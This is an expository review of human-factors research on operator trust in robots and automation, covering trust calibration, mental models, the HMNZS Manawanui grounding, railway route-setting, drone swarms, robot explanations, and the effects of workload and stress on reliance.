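# Operator trust in long-term work with robots: understanding the machine, treating it as a teammate, trusting oneself

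## What does it mean to trust a robot, and what does working with one demand of the operator?

Operator trust is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. An operator directs, supervises or works alongside a machine and is responsible for the result. The machines here are autonomous systems, which pursue a goal and choose their actions without step-by-step human control. A robot is an autonomous system with a body or a vehicle. Some robots guard buildings, and others look for explosives or survivors in disaster areas. All of them make mistakes, so the operator has to keep judging how much of the work to leave to the robot.

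The problem of how far to trust a machine is older than robots. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See whose definition of trust researchers still use, begins with accidents. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course for 24 hours and run aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

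### A patrol behind a robot

In *Trust in the Danger Zone*, Lin, Panganiban and colleagues (2022) paired 118 people with a simulated robot that checked a city route ahead of a motorcade. At each of 24 scenes, the robot reported in a short text whether it judged a threat to be present, and the participant rated how much they trusted that decision. In a full working day of this job, an operator might ride at the head of a convoy for eight hours while a robot drives in front, stops at junctions, culverts and parked vans, and reports "threat" or "no threat". After each report, the operator must halt the convoy, send someone to look, or drive on. Halting takes time and leaves the vehicles standing in the open, but driving past a real bomb gets people killed.

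Lee and See define trust as the operator's attitude that the machine will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and a failure could harm them. The patrol meets every part of this definition. The operator would not need to trust the robot if they could safely see around each corner themselves.

Reliance is something the operator does, such as acting on the robot's report, handing it a task, or leaving it unchecked. It comes in degrees. For example, after the robot gives an all-clear, the operator can drive on at full speed, or slowly with someone watching the roadside.

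Researchers have not always distinguished the two. Lee and See collect definitions of trust as an expectation, as a willingness to act, and as the state of being exposed to risk. The most widely used definition at the time, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published in 1995, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whether or not one can monitor that party. Lee and See organise these definitions using a framework from Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. On the patrol, the operator believes that the robot found the last two devices, comes to trust it, intends to halt whenever it reports a threat, and halts if there is time.

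Trust and reliance usually diverge at that last step. When an operator has to listen to a radio, update a map and answer four drivers, their workload (the share of their mental capacity that the tasks take up) is near its limit. This operator may think poorly of the robot and still wave the convoy on at every all-clear, because they have no attention to spare for checking. Another operator, who has driven the same road for two years, thinks the robot is excellent but still gets out to inspect the culvert because of self-confidence, the belief in their own ability to do the job without the machine. An observer who only counted how often each operator followed the robot would wrongly conclude that the first trusted it more.

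Lee and See name both of these influences and add others. For example, an operator may trust an automatic function but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. They therefore claim only that trust guides reliance, without fully determining it, and that it matters most where the machine is too complex for anyone to understand completely and no written procedure covers the situation. Trust matters less in a stable job with fixed rules.

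### When trust fits the machine

An operator's trust in a robot should be calibrated, meaning that it matches what the robot can do in the situation at hand. Trust that exceeds the robot's abilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust. For the corresponding errors of behaviour, Lee and See take two terms from Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. Workload and self-confidence also affect behaviour, so an operator can misuse a robot without overtrusting it.

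The words "in the situation at hand" matter because, as Lin and colleagues point out, the value of a threat report depends on how common threats are in the area as well as on the robot's accuracy. Some invented figures show how much difference the frequency of threats makes. Suppose the robot reports a threat at 90 per cent of the stops that have one and at 10 per cent of the stops that do not.

- In a district where one stop in four is dangerous, 1,000 stops produce 225 correct alarms and 75 false ones. Three threat reports in four are right.
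- In a district where one stop in 50 is dangerous, 1,000 stops produce 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones. Fewer than one threat report in six is right, though of the 884 all-clears only two are wrong.

The robot and its error rates are the same in both districts. A well-calibrated operator in the quiet district would strongly trust the all-clears and treat each alarm as a reason to look more closely. An operator who kept a habit from the dangerous district, where most alarms were real, would overtrust the alarms without having misjudged the robot.

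Lee and See add two refinements that matter for a machine with many functions. Resolution is how finely an operator's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If the robot's camera is good at noon and nearly useless at dusk, but the operator trusts it almost equally at both times, resolution is poor. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular part or function of the machine. The robot that Lin and colleagues simulated justified its reports to half of the participants with physical measurements, such as a sensor detecting a weapon, and to the rest with psychological cues, such as a facial expression. An operator whose trust had high functional specificity might believe a real robot's reports about radiation but ignore its reports about a bystander's mood.

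According to Lee and See, to keep trust at the right level, an operator needs information about the machine's performance (what it does and how well), its process (how it works) and its purpose (what its designers built it for). Much of this has to come from the machine itself. Transparency usually means the information a machine gives about its actions, the reasons for them, and its uncertainty.

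Operators also differ in how much they trust a robot before it has done anything. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) summarises Hoff and Bashir's model, which divides trust into three layers by source. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, across systems and settings. Situational trust depends on present circumstances, such as the task and the conditions on the road. Learned trust is the operator's evaluation of this particular system, based on past experience and the current encounter. A new recruit who likes gadgets may start the patrol with high dispositional trust and little or no learned trust. After a year on the road, learned trust should play a larger part.

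Researchers have not settled how much weight the dispositional layer deserves. Lin and colleagues describe an early meta-analysis which found that operators' characteristics were only weakly related to trust in robots, while characteristics of the robot and its environment had stronger effects. Few studies of human characteristics existed at the time, and the analysts warned against drawing strong conclusions from the result. A later meta-analysis found a moderate relation between human characteristics and trust, but it covered automated systems other than robots.

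### Three demands on the operator

Much of this theory was developed around autopilots and process controllers. Lin and colleagues argue that the older models do not fully account for two features of intelligent autonomous systems, incomprehensibility and social agency. Each places a demand on the operator that a simpler machine would not.

Working with a robot that is hard to understand is cognitively demanding, because it draws on the operator's attention, memory and understanding. Suppose that at the ninth stop the robot reports a threat from a parked van that looks like every other van on the street. The operator cannot tell whether the robot has detected traces of explosive or misread a shadow, so they have to rely on a mental model, an idea of how the machine works that lets them predict what it will do. An inaccurate or incomplete mental model can influence what people attend to and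 do as much as a correct one. Lin and colleagues suggest that the ability to tolerate ambiguity and complexity may also matter for trust in machines that are hard to understand.

Social agency is the capacity of some systems to assess how the operator is doing and respond as a colleague might, by taking on extra tasks, signalling what they intend to do next, or showing that they are ready to help. Suppose the robot detects that the operator is answering more and more slowly, and offers to check the next three side streets by itself. This places a social demand on the operator, who must decide what sort of partner the machine is and coordinate with it on those terms. An operator who regards the robot as an advanced tool will see the offer as a function to switch on or off, while one who regards it as a teammate may take it as support or as a comment on their competence.

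The choice affects what trust means. Matthews, Cumings and colleagues (2026), in *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?*, observe that "help" in Lee and See's definition is ambiguous. A calculator helps an engineer by being correct, while a human assistant helps by understanding what the engineer is trying to achieve and adapting to it. They therefore separate performance-based trust, which depends on reliability and competence, from relation-based trust, which depends on qualities such as sincerity and ethical conduct. They describe their theory as preliminary because humanlike disagreements between people and AI systems are still new and there is little evidence about them.

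The self-regulative demand requires operators to monitor their own confidence, effort and checking, and adjust them. Suppose that in the seventh hour the robot reports a threat at a junction where the operator sees nothing wrong. The operator needs this self-monitoring to decide whether the robot is mistaken or they are tired and have missed something. According to Matthews and colleagues, research on conventional automation suggests that operators commonly resolve such conflicts by disregarding the machine and returning to their own judgement. This habit wastes the machine's advice when it is better than the operator's judgement, and takes away the chance to learn when that is the case.

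This third demand has a different origin from the other two. Lin and colleagues do not list it among the novel features of autonomous systems, and Lee and See treat self-confidence as an influence on reliance that is distinct from trust. The closest precedent for considering all three together is research on stress, where they appear as sources of stress rather than of trust. In *Metacognition, Hardiness, and Grit as Resilience Factors*, Matthews, Panganiban and colleagues (2019) used a simulation of drone operations and traced operators' stress to the cognitive demands of the work and its broader social context. They added that dysfunctional metacognitions, meaning unhelpful beliefs about one's own thinking and worrying, may leave people more vulnerable to stress.

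*A new era for stress research* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2024), a broader review of stress and digital technology by some of the same researchers, instead divides the subject into the individual user, the organisation and the wider culture, and places work with AI and robots at the level of the individual. The three demands are therefore a way of ordering the evidence, not a validated scale. They also overlap in practice. The puzzling report about the van is a cognitive problem, but it also becomes a self-regulative one once the operator wonders whether a fresher operator would have spotted something.

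### Measuring trust

Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires. Wenskovitch and colleagues designed a procedure for testing software that recommends actions to power-grid operators. After every trial, participants fill in a questionnaire, rating statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Some statements concern cognitive grounds for trust, such as whether the system seems reliable, competent and understandable, and others concern emotional grounds, including faith in the system and personal attachment to it. The researchers also measure workload with a rating scale and heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, which falls as mental workload rises. They tried the procedure in a pilot test with one participant, so the study illustrates a method but can't show how grid operators in general respond.

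Wenskovitch and colleagues note that such a questionnaire measures perceived reliability, which may differ from the system's actual performance. Respondents may also say what they think others want to hear. For example, an operator may praise a robot because their commander has just bought it. *Improving Measurement of Trust Dynamics in Human-Agent Teams* (Ficke, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) lists this bias, known as social desirability, among the limits of self-report.

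Different trust questionnaires may also not measure the same thing. Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, compared trust scales using a statistical technique that tests which answers vary together, and found that the scales measured two constructs. Two studies of "trust" can therefore disagree because they asked about different attitudes. Matthews and colleagues (2026) similarly object that trust measures for robots typically fail to separate performance-based from relation-based trust. A low score after the patrol might mean that the robot missed a device, or that the operator dislikes taking direction from it. *Sensitivity of Self-Report Measures of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2025) also starts from the concern that surveys written for human teams or for ordinary automation may not capture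 what is particular to teams that mix people and autonomous agents.

A long questionnaire at the end of a shift also reduces the whole shift to one score. Researchers can instead ask for a single rating after each report and track how trust changes during the task. They may lose little sensitivity by doing so. *Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared two validated questionnaires with a single question in a simulated COVID-19 triage task and found them equivalent at detecting changes in trust. But a single rating doesn't show why trust changed, and each request for one interrupts the work and adds slightly to the operator's workload.

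Researchers can measure trust without questioning the operator by logging whether the operator accepts, verifies or rejects a report. Hartzler compared such actions with a real-time trust rating and found that behaviours indicating high trust were more common when people reported high trust. But Matthews and colleagues (2026) warn that stated trust can diverge from objective measures of use. For example, a log of the overloaded patrol operator's day would show that the operator accepted nearly every report, but it would not capture the operator's doubts.

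Ratings and logs are not enough to establish calibration, which also requires knowing how often the robot was right. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the robot's accuracy and knows the right answer for every scene, but on a real road the right answer may never be known. Wenskovitch and colleagues met the same difficulty with power grids, where it is hard to establish the truth about preventive actions. If the convoy halts at the van and nothing explodes, the robot may have raised a false alarm or the halt may have prevented an attack, and the operator drives on without finding out which.

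## Does an operator have to understand a machine in order to trust it?

On the patrol, an operator may never learn whether a threat report was right, so the robot's track record is an incomplete guide. The operator could instead trust the robot because they understand how it arrives at its reports, or because they cannot follow what it does and still have to decide whether to drive on. Researchers have defended both accounts, which seem to conflict.

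On the first account, trust grows from understanding. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, describe two common definitions of trust that researchers borrowed from relationships between people. Both divide trust into three stages. The operator first forms a mental model accurate enough to predict what the machine will do, and then judges how competently it does its job. The last stage is faith, which becomes important when the machine is more competent than the operator. The operator then cannot evaluate its work and must instead judge whether it is responsible.

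Lee and See argue that operators rely on trust when a machine is too complex to understand, much as patients without medical training trust a surgeon.

Each account can hold for the same operator and robot. Someone who has watched the patrol robot's camera for months knows that it performs badly at dusk and trusts it less then. The same person may have no idea how the software classifies chemical traces, but trust the chemical sensor because it has been right before and because they believe its designers built it with care. Understanding can support trust where the machine behaves regularly and the operator sees enough to learn the pattern. Otherwise, the operator has to trust the machine on other grounds or refuse to use it.

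Much of the conflict also depends on what "understanding" means. Most drivers can predict what their brakes will do without being able to explain the hydraulics. An operator can likewise trust a robot without knowing its inner workings, but it is hard to see how that trust could be well calibrated without some knowledge of the robot's limits. An operator who doesn't know that a camera works poorly at dusk, for example, won't know to trust it less then.

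### How a mental model forms

Railway signallers learn a machine's habits by working with it. Balfe and colleagues studied Automatic Route Setting (ARS), which they call Automated Route Setting. It has run on parts of the British rail network for decades. ARS reads the timetable, sets a route for each train, and decides which train goes first when some are running late. A signaller watches the screens and can step in at any time, by setting a route before ARS does or by switching ARS off on one section of track. ARS does not indicate which route it will set next, so signallers must rely on experience to decide when to step in.

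Suppose a new signaller learns in training that ARS follows the timetable and ranks late trains by priority. In the first weeks they notice that, at one junction, ARS routes a late express ahead of a local train. They add this rule to their mental model and expect the same to happen the next time an express is late. If it does, they leave ARS alone and become slightly more confident in the rule. If ARS holds the express back instead, they need a better rule, perhaps with an exception for when a freight train is waiting behind. Or they may decide that ARS is unpredictable and start setting the routes at that junction themselves.

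That last response slows learning. A signaller who always acts first never sees what ARS would have done, so they can keep a poor mental model for years without seeing any evidence against it. Signallers who always leave ARS alone see plenty of its decisions but may stop making predictions that could turn out wrong.

An operator's mental model may include a wrong rule, such as that ARS gives priority to every express when it does so only for some. An operator who knows all the rules can still be wrong about the machine's current state. Many machines have several modes, in which the same control has different effects. In mode confusion, the operator believes the machine is in one mode when it is in another, and so predicts its behaviour from the wrong rules.

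### The grounding of HMNZS Manawanui

The New Zealand navy lost a ship to mode confusion in October 2024. HMNZS Manawanui was surveying uncharted water beside a reef off Samoa, with 75 people on board. It steered with two azimuth thrusters, which are propellers that swivel to push a ship in any direction. The crew could control the thrusters by hand from the bridge or let the autopilot use them to hold a compass heading. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* used the ship's data recorder to reconstruct what happened on the evening of 5 October:

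- At 18:11 the ship turned, under hand control, onto a heading of 340°, towards land.
- By about 18:13 it was back in autopilot.
- At 18:14:47 the officer of the watch moved the controls to turn right. The thrusters did not follow, and the ship held its heading.
- Just before 18:16 the officer raised the power to about 75 per cent and reported that there was no steering to the right.
- At 18:17:00 the controls were at full power astern, but both thrusters were still pushing the ship forwards.
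- At 18:17:59 the ship hit the reef at about 10.7 knots, having started the approach at about 6.
- At 18:27:40 the crew disengaged the autopilot and regained full control of the thrusters.

Shortly afterwards the recorder picked up someone on the bridge saying "it was in auto and I didn't realise". By then the ship was stuck. Everyone abandoned it safely, and it caught fire and sank.

According to RNZ's *Manawanui sinking report released* (2024), the head of the navy said the crew mistakenly blamed the thrusters when the ship failed to respond. The ship had sailed a day late because of a thruster defect, which may have made that explanation easier to believe. A broken thruster and an autopilot holding the ship on course would both keep it from turning, so the crew could not tell which was the cause by adding power or changing the thruster angle.

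The ship's mode was also easy to lose track of. According to the court's reconstruction, the ship went from hand control to autopilot, back to hand control and into autopilot again in about nine minutes. Investigators later inferred the mode from the thrusters' movements, because under autopilot the left thruster stayed in line with the ship while the right one steered. An officer on a ship heading for a reef had little time to do the same.

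The crew could have saved the ship even without knowing the autopilot better. They believed a thruster had failed, and the first step in the correct drill for that was to take the ship out of autopilot, which would have removed the actual fault. A written procedure can thus protect an operator whose mental model is wrong.

The crew did not know they were relying on the autopilot, so their opinion of it had little to do with the result, and the accident was not simply a case of overtrust. Confusion about the mode was not the only cause either. The court listed twelve contributing factors, including poor planning, haste and gaps in training. The supervisor on the bridge had not completed all the thruster courses. But the officer of the watch did hold the navy's endorsement for that particular ship, so formal qualification did not guarantee that an officer would know the ship's mode at a given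 moment.

### Who trusts a signalling system in daily use?

The signallers whom Balfe and colleagues observed had much more time to learn their machine. All 21 were men with at least five years' experience of ARS, and they worked at eight workstations in four signalling centres. For 90 minutes in the late afternoon, an observer noted every five seconds whether the signaller was monitoring the screens, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated to signalling, which the researchers called quiet time. The signallers then used a five-point scale to rate 19 statements about how reliable, competent and predictable ARS was, how well they understood it, and whether they trusted it overall.

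On average, the signallers spent 48 per cent of the time monitoring, 9 per cent intervening and 22 per cent in quiet time. One signaller intervened for 1 per cent of the session and another for 19 per cent, while quiet time ranged from 4 to 66 per cent. Workstations differ in traffic and layout, but signallers who worked at the same desk with the same timetable also differed widely.

The signallers' overall trust in ARS was neutral on average. They all agreed that it performed well in normal running, strongly disagreed that it coped with disruption, and mostly considered it less competent than themselves. Even so, only one signaller chose not to use it during an observation. The rest let it set most of the routes and overrode it where they expected trouble, so their trust looks well calibrated.

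The researchers compared the signallers who intervened most at each workstation with those who intervened least, to see what was associated with heavier or lighter use of ARS. Of the 19 signallers, five were in the high group and eight in the low group. Those who intervened least agreed more strongly that they trusted ARS, understood how it worked, and understood why it made its decisions. They also found it more predictable and were happier with its feedback. The groups differed on only one of six statements about reliability and competence. Signallers who monitored a lot did not differ from those who monitored little.

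Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more than reliability or competence in real safety-critical systems, and that trust there may differ fundamentally from trust in the laboratory. The claim about understanding is plausible, but the contrast with laboratory work has a simpler explanation. Experimenters deliberately make some machines less reliable than others, so differences in reliability can explain why some participants trust more. The signallers all used the same mature system, so its reliability could hardly explain why two people at the same desk treated it differently, even if their trust depended heavily on that reliability.

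The study also measured how well signallers thought they understood ARS, which may differ from how well they actually understood it. Someone who rarely intervenes might come to feel that they understand the system because they seldom test their expectations. The study compared 19 statements across three activities, and about three of those 57 comparisons would look significant by chance. Nine were significant, so chance is unlikely to account for all of them, but it could account for some. A stable level of understanding also cannot explain why one signaller, observed twice at the same smoothly running workstation, intervened far more on one day than on the other.

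One result supports both accounts of trust. The signallers who intervened least claimed to understand ARS best, and they were also more likely to agree that it would handle a situation even when they had no reason to expect it to. This is faith in the sense described above. Experienced operators apparently keep this faith as they learn to understand a system. They may rely on understanding in the cases they know and extend their confidence from there to the cases they don't. Extending it is riskier, especially with a system that the same signallers considered poor under disruption.

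### Judging several machines at once

A signaller has one automated system to learn, while a fighter pilot may soon have to supervise several drones. With four drones, the pilot has less attention for each one and has to remember which drone made which mistake. The pilot also has to decide what one drone's mistake implies about the other three.

*The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, a set of slides by Mator and Piper on a United States Air Force study, describes two theories of how operators trust multiple machines. In the component-specific theory, the operator judges each machine on its own reliability, while in the system-wide theory, one machine's errors lower the operator's trust in all of them. In a 2009 experiment by Keller and Rice, errors by unreliable components reduced people's trust in reliable ones, which researchers call the pull-down effect or the contagion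 effect.

The effect is usually described as a bias, but it can be good reasoning when the machines share a fault. Suppose a pilot thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the software on all four drones has a bug. With the bug, each drone makes an error on 20 per cent of its flights, and without it on 2 per cent. Before the mission, the pilot should expect any given drone to err about 4 per cent of the time:

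0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.038

If the first drone then makes an error, the probability of a bug rises from 10 to about 53 per cent:

(0.10 × 0.20) ÷ 0.038 ≈ 0.53

The expected error rate of the other three rises to about 11 or 12 per cent, roughly three times what it was. The pilot is right to trust them less, although they have made no errors. But if a bird had damaged the first drone's wing, its error would be no reason to doubt the others. To tell these cases apart, the pilot needs some understanding of why the drone failed.

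*Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, the completed Air Force study by Lyons, Mator and colleagues, tested whether experienced operators show the effect in a realistic setting. Dolan (2024) reports in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* that thirteen active or retired fighter pilots flew six missions in a cockpit simulator, each with four drones. In four of the missions, one drone made an error, which Mator and Piper describe as lagging behind in the formation before correcting itself. Pilots had 20 seconds to report it, after which a controller pointed it out over the headset. At the end of each mission, the pilot chose one drone to attack a ground target.

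The unreliable drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust in the reliable ones. Pilots reported a higher workload for the unreliable drone, and lower workload was associated with higher trust. The researchers had also expected that giving the drones different names and apparently different capabilities might help, because pilots would then see them as separate types, but it made no detectable difference.

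Lyons told Dolan that the study was small and needs replication. With thirteen pilots, a modest pull-down effect could easily have gone undetected. The task also made judging several machines much easier. The error was visible, only one drone made it, and the controller soon told any pilot who missed it. The pilots didn't have to work out which drone was at fault, as they might if four drones had searched the same ground and failed. The study also had no novices flying the same missions, so it cannot show that experience protected the pilots. The realistic setting or the obvious error could have had the same effect.

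### Explanations from the robot

The officers on the Manawanui did not know what mode their ship was in, and the signallers could not see which route ARS was about to set. The usual remedy for both problems is to make the machine more transparent.

In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) tested whether an explanation protects trust when a robot does something unexpected. In a virtual military mission, each of the 82 participants, mostly university students, worked with a four-legged robot to reach a drop zone in time to collect supplies from a helicopter. The robot chose the route, and the participant followed closely while counting red and blue barrels that might contain bombs.

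In a training mission, the robot took the planned route over a bridge, which gave all participants the same mental model of what it would do. In the real mission, it turned off the route. For half of the participants, it turned without speaking. The other half heard spoken updates throughout the mission, including one at the turn: "A faster alternative route has been detected, because the river had dried up." At the end, some participants read on a screen that the shortcut had worked and the team had arrived two minutes early, while others read that they had met quicksand and missed the helicopter. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the four combinations and measured how trustworthy participants found the robot at four points in the study, on a scale from 1 to 7.

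Ratings fell when the robot took the detour without explanation but stayed stable when it explained why. Immediately after the turn, the robot that explained itself scored 1.2 points higher than the silent one, and the gap narrowed to 0.8 points by the end of the mission. During training, when the robot did what everyone expected, its updates had made no difference. This suggests that participants valued the explanation because it made sense of a move they had not expected, and makes it less likely that they just preferred a robot that talked. Kox and colleagues acknowledge, however, that only the explaining robot had a voice, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of what the robot said from the effect of hearing it speak.

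The mission's outcome affected participants' ratings of the robot more than its explanation did. At the end, participants whose mission had succeeded rated the robot 1.6 points higher than those whose mission had failed. Ratings of a robot that had turned off silently and succeeded did not differ significantly from ratings of one that had explained itself and failed.

### Can an explanation raise trust too far?

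An explanation might raise trust whether or not the robot deserves it, and the results of Kox and colleagues give this objection some support. The robot's explanation was wrong for the participants who met quicksand, since the riverbed had not fully dried up. Yet the researchers found no sign that the benefit of explaining depended on whether the detour worked. Failure lowered trust by about the same amount with or without an explanation, and participants still trusted the robot that had given a mistaken reason more than the one that had given none.

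With about 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but its results suggest that the explanation raised trust without making it more discriminating. Kox and colleagues call transparency a major contributor to calibration, but their experiment measured trust after a single detour, which is too little to establish calibration. A direct test would give the same kind of explanation to people working with a good robot and people working with a poor one, over many decisions. The difference in trust between the two robots should grow if explanations improve calibration, whereas trust in both should rise together if explanations only reassure.

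Balfe and colleagues describe earlier research with similar findings. Operators who learned why automation might make mistakes could maintain their trust in it and keep using it, and good feedback could even counter the loss of trust that low reliability causes. Balfe and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which automation that was less than 70 per cent reliable was worse than none. Explaining mistakes therefore helps operators if it persuades them to forgive a good system's rare errors, but harms them if it keeps them using a system that is right only 60 per cent of the time.

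Participants in the robot experiment couldn't check or act on the explanation, because they couldn't see the river when the robot turned and had to follow the robot wherever it went. A convoy commander who heard that the river had dried up, however, might remember last night's rain and order the robot back to the bridge. An explanation is more likely to improve calibration when the operator can check its claim and has time to act on the result. Kox and colleagues suggest that future robots should let people ask questions and request more details. They also agree with an earlier proposal that a robot should ask permission before it departs from a plan, or that the team should agree in advance when it may do so.

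A second objection is that explanations add work for operators, who have to listen to or read each one when they may already be busy. In the study by Kox and colleagues, participants who heard the updates did not report a higher workload than the others, and they counted the barrels just as accurately. But the robot made only four short statements per mission, and it spoke them aloud while participants counted by eye. The researchers note that transparency raised workload in some earlier studies, lowered it in others and made no difference in still others. These mixed results are not surprising, because "transparency" covers anything from one spoken sentence to a screen full of data.

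The time an operator spends listening to explanations depends heavily on how often the robot gives them. If the patrol robot makes 120 decisions in a shift and spends ten seconds explaining each one, the operator listens for 20 minutes. Explaining only the twelve decisions that depart from the plan would cut this to two minutes. In the training mission, updates about expected behaviour had no measurable effect on trust, which suggests that the operator would lose little. But the robot would need a good estimate of what its operator expects. On the Manawanui, the autopilot was supposed to hold a steady course and did so, so a system that reported only its own departures from the plan would have reported nothing before the ship reached the reef.

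Researchers have begun to treat attention and trust as a single design problem. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (2026) concerns fighter aircraft in which an autopilot does the manoeuvring while the pilot manages the rest of the air battle. The researchers looked for ways to direct pilots' attention to the autopilot when necessary for safety, and to influence how much they trusted it, while keeping their workload low.

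Some of the explaining can also take place before the work starts. Kox and colleagues think the running commentary had no effect during training because everyone had already seen a demonstration that made it unnecessary. Such a briefing adds no work for the operator during the mission, but it can cover only situations that someone thought of beforehand. In this experiment, for example, the demonstration had shown a river full of water.

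## What do workload, stress and fatigue do to trust?

An operator can check a robot's explanation or camera feed only if there is time. Suppose the patrol operator needs 45 seconds to check a report, and the radio, the map and the drivers take up 35 minutes of every hour. That leaves 25 minutes, enough for 33 checks. The operator can check every report in open country, where the robot sends 20 an hour, but in a town, where it sends 60, at least 27 go unchecked however much the operator trusts the robot.

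When demands exceed capacity in this way, operators may hand over tasks they would otherwise keep, check less, and accept advice sooner. Their reliance can then rise without any change in trust. *Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier research in which people who trusted automation more also used it more. In that research, a high workload weakened the link so much that people used automation they did not trust.

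A shortage of time can lead operators to rely on the robot either more or less. They can drive on at every all-clear, or they can ignore the robot and go by a quick look at the road. Both save the 45 seconds it takes to check a report, and experiments have found both responses.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking a machine less than its errors warrant. Automation bias means accepting a machine's advice instead of looking for other evidence and weighing it. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link complacency to missing advice and automation bias to wrong advice. For example, a robot drives past a bomb without reporting it, and the operator, who has stopped watching the road, misses it too. In a case of wrong advice, the robot reports that a van is safe, and the operator drives on although a wire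 is hanging from the van's door.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain both complacency and automation bias through attention. In their account, complacency occurs when an operator has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The manual tasks have an advantage because a radio call, for example, goes unanswered if the operator ignores it, while the robot keeps working and is usually right.

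The advantage of checking less often grows as the machine improves. If each check takes ten seconds, an operator finds an error about every two minutes of checking when the machine errs once in 12 decisions, but only about every 17 minutes when it errs once in 100. Checking a very reliable machine less often is therefore partly sensible, and researchers who call it complacency have to show that the harm from missed errors outweighs the benefit of the time saved.

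*Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) points out that this account implies automation that lightens the load should make over-reliance less likely. That would not necessarily follow if overtrust were the cause, because an operator who thinks too highly of a machine may leave it unchecked even when the workload is low.

### Stress and coping

A light workload can be stressful, and a heavy one may not be. In *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*, Matthews describes three states that researchers in this field commonly distinguish. Task engagement combines energy, motivation and concentration. When it is low, people are tired, apathetic and easily distracted, which is one form of fatigue. Distress combines tension, low mood and low confidence. Worry combines self-consciousness, low self-esteem and intrusive thoughts about the task or personal matters.

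People rate these states in a questionnaire before and after a task. They usually rate workload separately, on the NASA Task Load Index, which covers mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. According to Matthews, demanding tasks reliably cause distress, and distress correlates with rated workload at about 0.5. A correlation of that size means the two share only about a quarter of their variation.

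Part of the rest may come from how operators judge their situation. They weigh the demands of the work against the resources they have to meet them, and cope accordingly. One patrol operator who receives 60 reports an hour might decide that the job is manageable if they check only culverts and parked vans, while another might conclude that they cannot keep up.

*An Investigation of Aptitude Requirements for Human Operators in Human-Automation Interaction* (Brady, Shermadou and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three styles of coping with stress. Task-focused coping means trying to solve the problem. Emotion-focused coping means dealing with the feelings, for instance by venting frustration, and avoidance means trying to ignore or forget the source of stress. Handing a task to a robot could be task-focused coping, if the operator wants to free attention for something more important, or avoidance,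 if the operator wants to stop thinking about a task that is going badly. A log of button presses would look the same in both cases.

Time pressure changes how people decide as well as how they feel. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) reviews models in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to reach a decision threshold. Pressure may lower that threshold, which makes decisions faster and potentially less accurate. On the patrol, the robot's "no threat" would at first be one clue among several, but with a lower threshold it might be enough by itself for a person to decide.

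In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf induced stress directly by putting some participants through a standard social stress test. They also offered some participants money. Participants learned patterns with advice from two AI partners, one reliable and one unreliable, which took turns every ten steps. Money affected reliance on the reliable partner more than stress did, and both had little or no effect on reliance on the unreliable one. Participants took longer to reject advice than to follow it, especially when it came from the reliable partner, and were slowest when they were both stressed and motivated by money. If disagreeing with a reliable machine takes extra thought, an overloaded operator is less able to do it.

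### Seventeen Army aviators

The US Army's aeromedical laboratory examined whether trust predicts what busy operators do. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports on 17 Army aviators, 16 of them men, who had flown about 2,190 hours on average. Each aviator did four computer tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications.

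Aviators could switch on automation for any job whenever they liked, which the researchers call delegation. If performance fell below a threshold, a prompt appeared on the screen, and switching the automation on in response counted as compliance. Reliance was how long the automation stayed on. Each aviator completed four trials of about five minutes, two with the automation set to 70 per cent reliability and two with it set to 90 per cent. Beforehand, they rated their general tendency to trust automation. They also rated their workload during the trials and their trust in this automation after each one.

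Aviators were more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was higher. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they complied and 15.9 when they did not. Delegation depended on the job rather than on workload. Of 68 recorded cases for each job, aviators delegated resource management in 59 and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Resource management and tracking need continuous adjustment, so delegating them may free more attention.

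Neither trust questionnaire predicted delegation, compliance or reliance, although aviators who tended to trust automation in general reported more trust after the trials. The automation's reliability also made no detectable difference to their use of it. The researchers suggest that the aviators may have considered 70 per cent reliability good enough.

Each 10 per cent increase in use of the automation went with a task score about one point higher. Rated workload did not fall, however, perhaps because the aviators kept supervising the automation after switching it on, which replaced some of the work it saved them.

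With 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate relation between trust and use. Each trust score also covered a whole trial with four automated jobs. An aviator who trusted the automation with tracking but not with communications would have had to give one score for both, and that score could not have predicted which job they would hand over. The study is good evidence against forecasting use from a general trust questionnaire, but weaker evidence against the idea that trust guides reliance, since the aviators may have relied on whichever function they trusted.

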